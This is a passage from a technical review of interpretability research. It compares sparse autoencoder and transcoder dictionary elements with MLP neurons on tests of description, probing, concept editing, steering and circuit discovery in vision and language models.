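Chiaburu and colleagues adapted Bills and colleagues' score to images. They divided each picture into a 4 × 4 grid, had one model caption each square, and gave the captions to a language model. The language model then described the SAE element and predicted its activation on each square. When they shuffled the captions, the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero.

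They checked the method against 16 people who described two elements, one for branches and one for water, and predicted where each would be active in new pictures. Across 14 pictures, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the agreement could be weak or strong. Two elements are also too few to show that the score ranks elements as people would.

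Chiaburu and colleagues then computed seven measures for 27 combinations of SAE design, image network and dataset. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.6 or below −0.6, and two of those correlations were contrary to expectation. For example, sparser codes were associated with dictionaries whose most similar elements overlapped more. The automated score did not correlate strongly with any other measure. They conclude that no single measure is enough to establish that a vision SAE is interpretable.

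The results by design support this for reconstruction. The scores below are averages over nine combinations of network and dataset.

| SAE design | Share of elements active | Explained variance | Average automated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.35 |

All three designs reconstructed the activations well, but their automated scores differed by a factor of more than four. Two of the three, both ReLU SAEs, were hardly sparse. They used about 6,000 of their 12,288 elements at a time to reconstruct a vector of at most 768 numbers, so their low scores are weak evidence about dictionaries that use 50 or 100 elements at a time.

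The ReLU dictionaries may also have learned very little. The highest similarity between any two elements was the same, 0.2111, for two different networks and all three datasets. Random directions would give about 0.2. The most likely explanation is that the dictionaries started from the same random values and many elements stayed close to them, much as in Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder.

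One of the disagreements may come from how Chiaburu and colleagues computed Pach and colleagues' similarity score. The version described in the previous section divides by the total weight of the image pairs, but Chiaburu and colleagues divide by the number of pairs, including those that don't activate the element. An element fully active on 1% of images, all of them identical, would score 1 on the first version and about 0.0001 on the second. A high score on the second version therefore mostly reflects how often an element is active.

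This affects the comparison between SAEs and the network's own units. In the final layer of DINOv2, the elements of a ReLU SAE had an average automated score of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the network's own coordinates. The similarity score was higher for the coordinates (0.060) than for the SAE (0.050), but this may have been only because the coordinates were active on more images. If the SAE's dictionary stayed nearly random, its advantage on the automated score must come mainly from the encoder.

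## Detecting and editing single concepts

The fifth premise is that the network uses the unit, which a good description of when the unit is active doesn't show. Researchers often test this premise with a concept they can already name, such as French text or the country a city is in. They check whether one or a few units can detect the concept, and whether changing those units changes the network's output as intended without changing anything else.

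### Sparse probing

A sparse probe is a classifier that has to detect a labelled concept from at most *k* units. A common way to choose the units is to give each unit *j* the score

s<sub>j</sub> = |average activation with the concept − average activation without it|,

keep the *k* units with the highest scores, and train a linear classifier on them.

Suppose fur, wheels and lettering each appear independently in half of all pictures. In the three-neuron layer, the best single neuron detects fur with 75% accuracy, the best two with 87.5%, and all three with 100%. The dictionary's fur element achieves 100% alone. A dictionary's advantage should therefore be clearest when *k* is small.

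Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, probed the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models for more than 100 properties of text. In early layers, they found the mixed neurons for compound words described in the section on superposition. In middle layers, they found single neurons that seemed to represent the context of a whole passage. One was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in code in other programming languages.

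They also set some of these neurons to zero. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing one neuron for French increased the model's loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed its loss on other text. This is good evidence that the network used the neuron. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, removing one neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%, possibly because other units carried the same information.

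A high probing score is weaker evidence than an ablation. One neuron detected scientific paper titles with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to affect the score. A low score for single neurons can also mislead. If a model has separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer", no single neuron will detect living female soccer players well, even though each of the three responds to one pattern.

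### Changing one fact about a city

An interchange intervention runs a network on one input but sets some of its units to the values they have on another input. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used such interventions to test whether units separate different facts about the same thing. Korznikov and colleagues used the same method in their editing test, replacing the coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo".

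For a target fact, Cause is the share of prompts about that fact for which the answer changes as intended. Iso is the share of prompts about other facts for which the answer stays the same. The overall score is

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2.

An edit that does nothing therefore gets about 50%.

Huang and colleagues compared SAE elements and single coordinates with distributed alignment search (DAS) on facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B. DAS uses examples of the desired answers to learn directions whose values can be swapped. A multi-task version also trains the directions to avoid changing other facts.

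| Units swapped | How researchers chose or trained them | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | No choice needed | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA directions | Classifier that predicts the fact | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE elements | Classifier that predicts the fact | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Single coordinates | Trained on the results of swaps | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS directions | Trained on the results of swaps | 56.5% | 57.3% |
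| Multi-task DAS directions | As above, and to preserve other facts | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE scored lower than single coordinates, but the comparison was unequal. Huang and colleagues chose the coordinates by how well swapping them worked, but chose the SAE elements only by how well they predicted the fact. Neither method scored much better than an edit that does nothing.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, made the comparison fairer by using the same training procedure to choose which units to swap in every basis. They tested whether the swaps could change the country the model gave for a city without changing the continent, and the reverse, for 40 cities whose country and continent the model predicted correctly. They call their baseline "neurons", but it consists of coordinates of the residual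 stream, which has no privileged basis. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent.

| Basis | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Single coordinates | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom's standard SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Two SAEs from Apollo | 54, 59 | 52, 57 | 44, 44 | 40, 39 |

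Only OpenAI's SAE did about as well as the coordinates. The others did worse, partly because of reconstruction error. In layer 1, replacing the activation vector with the Bloom SAE's unedited reconstruction left the model with only about half of its knowledge of the cities.

The coordinates were a weak baseline. To change the country in layer 1, the procedure swapped 89% of them, which changed the country 96% of the time but preserved the continent only 46% of the time. To change the continent, it swapped only 12%, which preserved the country 97% of the time but gave the intended continent only 48% of the time. Some of those successes needed no change because both cities were on the same continent. Like SAE elements, single coordinates therefore barely separated the two facts. DAS found directions that separate them, so the model's activations contain structure that these dictionaries failed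 to isolate.

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) later found similar results on a broader benchmark, *MIB*. DAS was best at locating known variables, and SAE elements were no better than the original coordinates. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements in a competition based on MIB from methods that use nonlinear functions to find the variables. This could mean that some variables don't lie along straight directions, but a more flexible method can also fit structure that the network doesn't use.

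### The MLP as a ready-made dictionary

MLP neurons are a stronger baseline than residual-stream coordinates. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared them with SAEs and transcoders on the same tests. They build on earlier work by Geva and colleagues, who described an MLP as a memory of keys and values. In a simple MLP, the output for an input vector **x** is

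MLP(**x**) = Σ<sub>i</sub> φ(**k**<sub>i</sub> · **x** + c<sub>i</sub>)**v**<sub>i</sub> + **b**,

where φ is the nonlinearity. The key **k**<sub>i</sub> contains neuron *i*'s input weights, and the value **v**<sub>i</sub> contains its output weights. This has the same form as a transcoder, with the neuron's activation as the coefficient and **v**<sub>i</sub> as the dictionary element. The MLP's "dictionary" needs no further training and gives the layer's output exactly, but nothing in its training explicitly limited how many neurons are active at once.

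Many recent models, including Gemma and Llama, get each neuron's activation by multiplying two values computed from the input. The output is still a sum of value vectors weighted by activations, so the comparison works the same way.

Ye and colleagues ran tests from *SAEBench* (2025) on every layer of GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used published SAEs trained on MLP outputs and, for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, published transcoders. They also tested a version of the neurons that kept only the ten largest activations for each token. The results below are for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 9,216 MLP neurons. Its SAE and transcoder have 16,384 elements each.

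| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Neurons | Top ten neurons | Neurons, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of units ever active | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Explained variance | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
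| RAVEL, other facts preserved | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | – |
| RAVEL, target fact changed | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | – |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons and SAE elements are about equally interpretable, with only a small advantage for SAEs on some measures. The margins of error are often much larger than the differences. For automated descriptions, for example, they are about ±0.25.

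**Absorption.** Neurons scored close to zero on absorption, the fault in which an element for a broad pattern misses cases that a narrower element covers. This makes sense because absorption lowers an SAE's sparsity penalty, and the MLP wasn't trained with one. But neurons in a random network also scored close to zero, so a low score doesn't show that a set of units contains anything useful.

In sparse probing, the SAE beat neurons by 0.019 in accuracy in Gemma and by 0.003 in the middle layer of Llama (0.879 to 0.876). A random network scored 0.798 in Gemma and 0.837 in Llama, so much of the accuracy doesn't depend on anything the network learned. SAEs with partly random weights also scored nearly as well as trained ones on this kind of test.

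The detection test for automated descriptions used 14 excerpts per unit, two of which were active. Labeling every excerpt inactive would be correct about 86% of the time, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores themselves. SAE elements scored 0.072 higher than neurons in Gemma and 0.066 higher in Llama. Keeping only the ten largest neuron activations reduced both gaps to 0.010. Most of the SAE's advantage therefore seems to come from ignoring weak activations rather than from better directions.

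**RAVEL.** The edits scored high on preserving other facts, as we would expect from edits that did almost nothing, since they almost never changed the target fact either. They probably failed because Ye and colleagues edited only one MLP's contribution, while the residual stream carried the same facts past it. This test therefore can't show which basis the network uses.

**Removing a misleading cue.** This test starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession. Researchers set the 20 units most responsible for the cue to zero and compute

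(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy of an ideal classifier − original accuracy).

If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 65% and an ideal classifier gets 90%, the score is about 0.17, which is what the SAE scored in Gemma. In Llama, the SAE scored 0.219 and the neurons 0.048, about the same as neurons in a random network. Keeping only the ten largest activations didn't raise the neurons' score. The SAE scores are the SAEs' best result in the comparison, and they concern the effect of an edit rather than a description. But Ye and colleagues found that the scores ranged from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on the number of units removed. The test also measures a classifier's predictions, so the result doesn't show that the language model itself uses the SAE's directions.

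### Directions learned from labels

If we already know which concept we want, we can use labelled examples to learn a direction for it. Two large comparisons show that this usually works better than looking for the concept in an SAE.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on up to 128 SAE elements with ordinary classifiers trained on the full activation vector. They used 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They expected SAEs to help most when examples were few, one class was rare, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. SAE probes gave no consistent improvement in any of these conditions.

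In most of these tests, Kantamneni and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the best method for each task, then measured how much adding SAE probes to the options helped. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. An encoder can't add information that the activation vector doesn't contain, so SAE probes could do better only by making the relevant information easier to learn from.

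*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering with 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Steering means changing a model's output by adding a multiple of a direction to its activation vectors. The simplest supervised direction is the difference between the average activation vectors for text with and without the concept. The detection score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings of how well the response includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

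| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE element with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE element chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing the SAE element with labelled examples instead of by its existing label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. The low first score was therefore largely due to the existing labels, which a language model had written. But better detection didn't improve steering, and the linear probe was among the best methods at detection and the worst at steering, so a direction's ability to detect a concept and its ability to control the output need to be tested separately.

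Jørgensen and Hansen dispute part of the steering result in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). When they selected and labeled SAE elements with a supervised procedure, steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in Wu and colleagues' tests. Dictionaries may therefore contain useful steering directions that automatic labels don't identify.

Neither Kantamneni and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues compared SAE elements with single neurons. Their results show limits to the usefulness of SAEs for known concepts, but not that neurons would do better.

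### Concepts that nobody has listed

A supervised method can't look for a concept that nobody has thought of. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are most useful for finding such concepts, for example an unsuspected pattern that biases a model's outputs. On this view, the negative results apply only to tasks where researchers specify the concept in advance. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't favour dictionaries over neurons, because researchers can also inspect neurons without choosing a concept first.

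Ye and colleagues' human check is closer to a test of discovery. They sampled 50 units of each kind from the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each unit, one author looked at the ten texts that activated it most, and classed it as superficial if it responded to something like a particular word, or as conceptual if it responded to a broader idea such as desserts.

| Units | Superficial | Conceptual | No clear pattern |
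|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top ten neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The SAE had only one more recognisable unit than the neurons, whereas Bricken and colleagues found a large gap in a one-layer model. However, with only 50 units of each kind, the study could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. The transcoder had 27 recognisable units and the neurons had 14. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though most of the additional units were superficial.

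The annotator wasn't told where the units came from, but in a separate task identified 86% of the ordinary neurons from the size and variability of their activations. For the other three kinds of unit, accuracy was between 13% and 28%, compared with 25% for guessing. The annotator may therefore have recognised neurons while judging them.

The methods can find different patterns even when they produce similar numbers of recognisable units. Ye and colleagues compared the transcoder's elements with the neurons' value vectors and found that 66% of the elements had a cosine similarity below 0.3 to every value vector. Only 3.2% had a similarity above 0.9 to any of them. Some of the unmatched elements responded to recognisable concepts. Ye and colleagues couldn't tell whether the transcoder had separated patterns that the neurons mix or learned patterns that the MLP doesn't use.

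## Tracing a model's computation through neurons or dictionary elements

The edits in the previous section each targeted a single concept. Researchers can also test which units a network uses by looking for a circuit, a small set of connected units that accounts for most of the network's behaviour on a whole task. If later layers respond to a dictionary's directions, a circuit of dictionary elements should need fewer units than a circuit of neurons.

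Suppose the layers after the three-neuron layer respond to the amount of fur, (a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> − a<sub>3</sub>) / 2. A circuit described in neurons then needs all three, while one described in dictionary elements needs only the fur element. If later layers respond to neuron 2 itself, the circuit needs either one neuron or two elements, because both fur and wheels activate neuron 2.

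### Measuring a circuit

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) compared the two kinds of circuit on a grammatical task. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", the language model Pythia-70M should score "are" higher than "is" as the next word. The margin *m* is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the incorrect one.

To test a circuit C, researchers fix every unit outside it at its average activation and measure the margin m(C). They compare this with the full model's margin, m(M), and with the margin when every unit is fixed, m(∅):

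Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

To measure completeness, researchers compute the same ratio with the circuit's units fixed and all others left free. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

Suppose the full model's margin is 5 and the margin with every unit fixed is 1. A circuit of 20 units gives a margin of 4.2, so its faithfulness is 3.2/4 = 0.8. If we fix those 20 units and free the rest, the margin is 3, so completeness is 2/4 = 0.5. The 20 units alone recover most of the difference in margin, but the rest of the model recovers half of it without them, so the circuit must be missing some units that carry the same information.

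### Circuits of SAE elements

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. Each SAE had 64 times as many elements as its input vector had dimensions. To choose units for a circuit, they compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". A unit's effect is the change in the margin when its activation on one input is replaced with its activation on the other.

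Running the model separately for every unit would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. If the gradient of the margin with respect to a unit's activation is 0.5, lowering that activation from 3 to 1 has an estimated effect of −1. They improved this estimate by averaging the gradient over ten steps between the two activations, a method based on integrated gradients. The circuit consists of the units with the largest estimated effects.

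Fewer than 100 SAE units explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Removing a few SAE units eliminated the model's ability to do the task, but achieving the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds. Online workers rated the SAE units significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

Small circuits did not always explain much, however. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", an 86-unit circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning it accounted for about a fifth of the model's performance. Marks and colleagues still inferred a plausible method from it, in which some units detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others carry this information past the end of the clause to the units that promote a matching verb.

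They also used circuits to correct a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. One of the researchers inspected the 67 elements in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and removed them. The table gives accuracy on new data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the right-hand column.

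| Units removed | Profession predicted correctly | Gender predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 elements, chosen by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 elements, chosen with labelled data | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with labelled data | 75.5% | 73.2% |

Marks and colleagues could not choose neurons by hand because they found almost none interpretable. In the comparison that uses labelled data, both kinds of unit get the same help, but removing 55 neurons may change the activation vectors much less than removing 55 dictionary elements. They also counted any coordinate as a neuron, including those of the residual stream. A weak choice of neurons can't fully explain the SAEs' advantage, though, because SAEs also did better than MLP neurons in Ye and colleagues' test of removing a misleading cue.

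### Reconstruction error inside a circuit

Marks and colleagues included each SAE's reconstruction error as an extra unit, so that the elements and the error add up to the original vector. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Each error unit is a whole vector with no interpretation, so counting it as one unit makes a circuit look simpler than it is.

Marks and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison with neurons unfair and repeated it without some or all of the error units. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be, while removing only those in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

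This is a general problem for the claim that a network uses a dictionary's elements. If researchers keep the error, their explanation includes a vector that nobody understands, and if they drop it, they are explaining a modified model that may behave differently. Explained variance doesn't measure how serious the problem is, because an error with 5% of the variance could contain the only trace of a rare pattern, and the model's answer could depend entirely on that pattern when it occurs.

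A layer's complete set of neurons has no reconstruction error, but a circuit of 200 neurons is an approximation because it fixes the other neurons at their average activations. Researchers can make the circuit more accurate by adding neurons, whereas adding elements from the same SAE can't remove the SAE's reconstruction error.

### Which neurons to compare

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies used the wrong neurons. These studies used the coordinates of an MLP's output rather than its hidden units, but only the hidden units are a privileged basis.

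The choice matters because every hidden unit writes to many output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 coordinates. If a single hidden unit encoded whether the subject was plural, a circuit of hidden units could represent this with that unit alone, but a circuit of output coordinates might need thousands of coordinates.

Arora and colleagues repeated the grammatical task with Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. When they chose units by integrated gradients, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with similar scores, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE elements.

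They found similar results in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 2B model, increasing the SAE's width from about 16,000 to 65,000 elements had little effect on the size of its circuits. The advantage over output coordinates also remained when they found circuits from single sentences instead of matched pairs. This matters because researchers often can't construct a matching input for the behaviour they want to explain.

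### A better way to score neurons

Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing how they estimated each neuron's effect. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so it can misestimate the effect of removing a unit. For example, SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of 2, the factor is about 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The gradient there is 1.09, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives 2.18, which is more than the output.

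Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging gradients over several steps, but it takes several passes through the network and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP instead.

1. Run the model on an input and record the factor by which each SiLU multiplies its input. Do the same for the attention weights and for the factors that rescale vectors between layers.
2. Treat all these factors as constants. In the example, the gradient becomes 0.88, and multiplying it by the input gives exactly 1.76.
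3. Halve the gradient wherever an MLP multiplies two values that both depend on the input.
4. Calculate the gradient of the margin in one backward pass. Multiply it by each neuron's activation, or by the difference between its activations on two paired inputs.

Step 3 prevents double counting. If the two values are 3 and 2, their product is 6. The gradient is 2 for the first value and 3 for the second, so multiplying each value by its gradient gives 6 both times, or 12 in total. Halving the gradients gives 3 for each value, for a correct total of 6.

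RelP uses the simplified model only to rank the neurons. Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model, so the simplification can't make a bad circuit look faithful.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is a tiny share of the possible units, since Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons and each is counted separately at every token position. RelP also slightly improved circuits made from MLP-output SAEs, but neuron circuits now matched them. Marks and colleagues found much smaller circuits with SAEs than with neurons, but that result depended on which neurons they compared and how they searched for circuits, so it is not good evidence that the network uses dictionary elements rather than neurons.

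But a circuit with few neurons can still be complicated. When Arora and colleagues traced connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8. A single neuron can also have more than one meaning. One neuron in a circuit for the grammatical task has negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive ones on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "to be able to".

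### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then studied a multi-step task. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had traced these steps in another model in 2025. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose elements can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with large effects on the answer. They picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found.

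To test the groups, they multiplied all the activations in a group by the same number, between −4 and 4. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions they tried.

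This is good evidence that some neurons have specific roles in the model's reasoning. However, the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew which categories to look for. The other 234 neurons remain unexplained. Some of the 23 fit their groups only loosely and are harder to interpret than the groups themselves. For example, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes or responds to words ending in "un".

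Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to understand easily. They call for better ways to group neurons and describe them automatically. This problem differs from the one that motivated SAEs, because even an accurate circuit can be too large to understand.

### Transcoder elements that match neurons

If circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of dictionary elements, the two may share some units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this on 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Because a transcoder imitates an MLP, its elements can be compared directly with the MLP's neurons.

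In these models, a neuron's activation on an input **x** is

a = φ(g)u, where g = **w**<sub>gate</sub> · **x** and u = **w**<sub>up</sub> · **x**.

When *g* is large and positive, φ(g) is close to *g*, so the activation is roughly *gu* and its gradient with respect to the input is about *u***w**<sub>gate</sub> + *g***w**<sub>up</sub>. This gradient points along **w**<sub>up</sub> + **w**<sub>gate</sub> if *g* and *u* are both 3, and along **w**<sub>up</sub> − **w**<sub>gate</sub> if *g* is 3 and *u* is −3. So the neuron responds to one direction when its activation is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat it as two units, which also helps with neurons like the one for plural subjects and foreign verbs.

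They count a transcoder element as a "neuron feature" if its encoder weights match one of these directions and its output direction matches the same neuron's output direction. Both cosine similarities must exceed a cut-off, which was 0.6 or 0.7 in most tests. The results below use 0.6, at a layer two thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model.

| Model | Share of dictionary matching a neuron | Share of all activations |
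|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Elements that match neurons are active more than ten times as often as the others, so a minority of elements can account for most activations. The share of activations that comes from matching elements depends on the cut-off for a match and the layers included. With a cut-off of 0.7, the share averaged over the later half of each model ranged from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders and exceeded half in seven.

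The matching elements are not exact copies of their neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical element was active only about a third as often as its neuron. The element may miss real cases of the neuron's pattern, or it may leave out unrelated inputs and so have a clearer meaning.

### Which elements recur between training runs

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In transcoders with about 262,000 elements, 14,200 elements matched a neuron, and 89% of these also appeared in the other run, compared with only about 3% of the remaining elements. Even with a million elements, only about 22,000 appeared in both runs, close to the 20,480 units obtained by splitting each of the layer's neurons in two.

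The elements that didn't match neurons also stayed closer to their random starting directions, as the SAE elements did in Korznikov and colleagues' work. When Shabalin and Piotrowski instead started the encoder at the neurons' directions, most elements stayed close to a neuron throughout training. The share of elements with an encoder similarity above 0.5 rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. An element's final direction can depend heavily on where training starts, so a close match doesn't always mean that training moved the element toward the neuron.

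In JumpReLU transcoders of the same width, about 67,000 elements recurred but only 13,000 matched a neuron, so at least four fifths of the recurring elements didn't match any. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these elements represent. This is an important exception to their claim that neuron features are most of what transcoders learn reliably, especially since most of the published transcoders they studied use JumpReLU.

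### Matching the MLP's local computation

A transcoder can match an MLP's output on an input but respond differently when that input changes. Suppose an MLP computes *x*<sup>2</sup> and a transcoder outputs 4 whenever *x* is near 2. Both give 4 at *x* = 2, but if *x* rises by 0.1, the MLP's output rises by about 0.4 and the transcoder's doesn't change.

The Jacobian is a matrix that lists how fast each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. For a transcoder, it is the sum over active elements of

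**d**<sub>j</sub>**e**<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>,

where **d**<sub>j</sub> is the element's output direction and **e**<sub>j</sub> contains its encoder weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared this matrix with the MLP's own Jacobian by cosine similarity. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder and about the same for the neuron-matching elements alone. For all the other elements together, it was about 0.05.

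This suggests that the other elements help predict the MLP's output but don't reflect how the MLP computes it. But the test favours neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from individual neurons. It also measures only the effects of very small changes, so an element could summarise the combined effect of many neurons over a larger range and still score badly.

An example from arithmetic shows why larger interventions are useful. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that are important for addition. Removing them reduced accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 elements in a published transcoder that write to the same part of the output, 63 of them closely aligned with neurons. Removing the contributions of all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%, but removing those of the 63 alone reduced it only to 75.2%. Removing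 the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of training. But removing all 87 did much more damage than removing the 63, which suggests that the other 24 contain information that can partly compensate for the loss of the 63.

### Replacing the MLP with a few neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski next replaced the MLPs with either transcoders or small sets of neurons. For each token, they kept only the most active neurons, typically between 32 and 128. They measured how much this changed the model's predictions by the KL divergence,

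Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln(p<sub>i</sub> / q<sub>i</sub>),

where p<sub>i</sub> is the original model's probability for token *i* and q<sub>i</sub> is the modified model's. It is 0 if all the probabilities are the same. If the original gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.2, and the modified model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19.

Without any correction, the neurons in Gemma 3 4B reconstructed the MLP's output worse than a constant prediction of its average would have. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct the selected neurons' output. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, although the transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output better. The same pattern appeared in other models.

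The two measures can give conflicting results because later layers may not use some parts of the MLP's output. An error in those parts worsens reconstruction without changing the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

However, they trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence and did not give the transcoders the same correction. The result shows that a few neurons contain enough information to preserve most of the model's predictions, but they may no longer beat transcoders in a fairer test that adds a similar map to both.

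On another measure, the replacement score, some transcoders scored higher than the selected neurons even without such a change. This score measures how completely a circuit accounts for the output through its units rather than through errors. With between 10 and 100 active units per token, the result held for Gemma Scope 2 transcoders but not for TopK transcoders.

### Word pairs and weaker activations

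Transcoders were much better at representing specific word combinations. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health", and searched the first six layers for the unit that best detected each pair. They then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit.

| Model | Transcoder elements | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
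| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.7% | 0.6% |

Neurons could still detect many of the pairs in a controlled test, especially when a probe combined several neurons, but they activated most strongly on something else. In this case, the dictionary clearly provides recognisable units that the neurons don't.

Part of the advantage comes from size. The Gemma transcoder has 262,144 elements per layer, compared with the MLP's 10,240 neurons, which leaves far more room for rare word pairs. The training method also matters. The Qwen result comes from a transcoder with nested dictionaries, and an ordinary TopK transcoder for the same model reached only 2.6%. Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B, where 20.1% of the chosen neurons passed the test. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs and uses only a few for each token.

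On a broader set of 113 classification tasks, single neurons matched or outperformed single transcoder elements in all eight models tested. This is consistent with the word-pair result, because a unit can do well in a probe without responding mainly to the concept being tested, as with the neuron for scientific paper titles.

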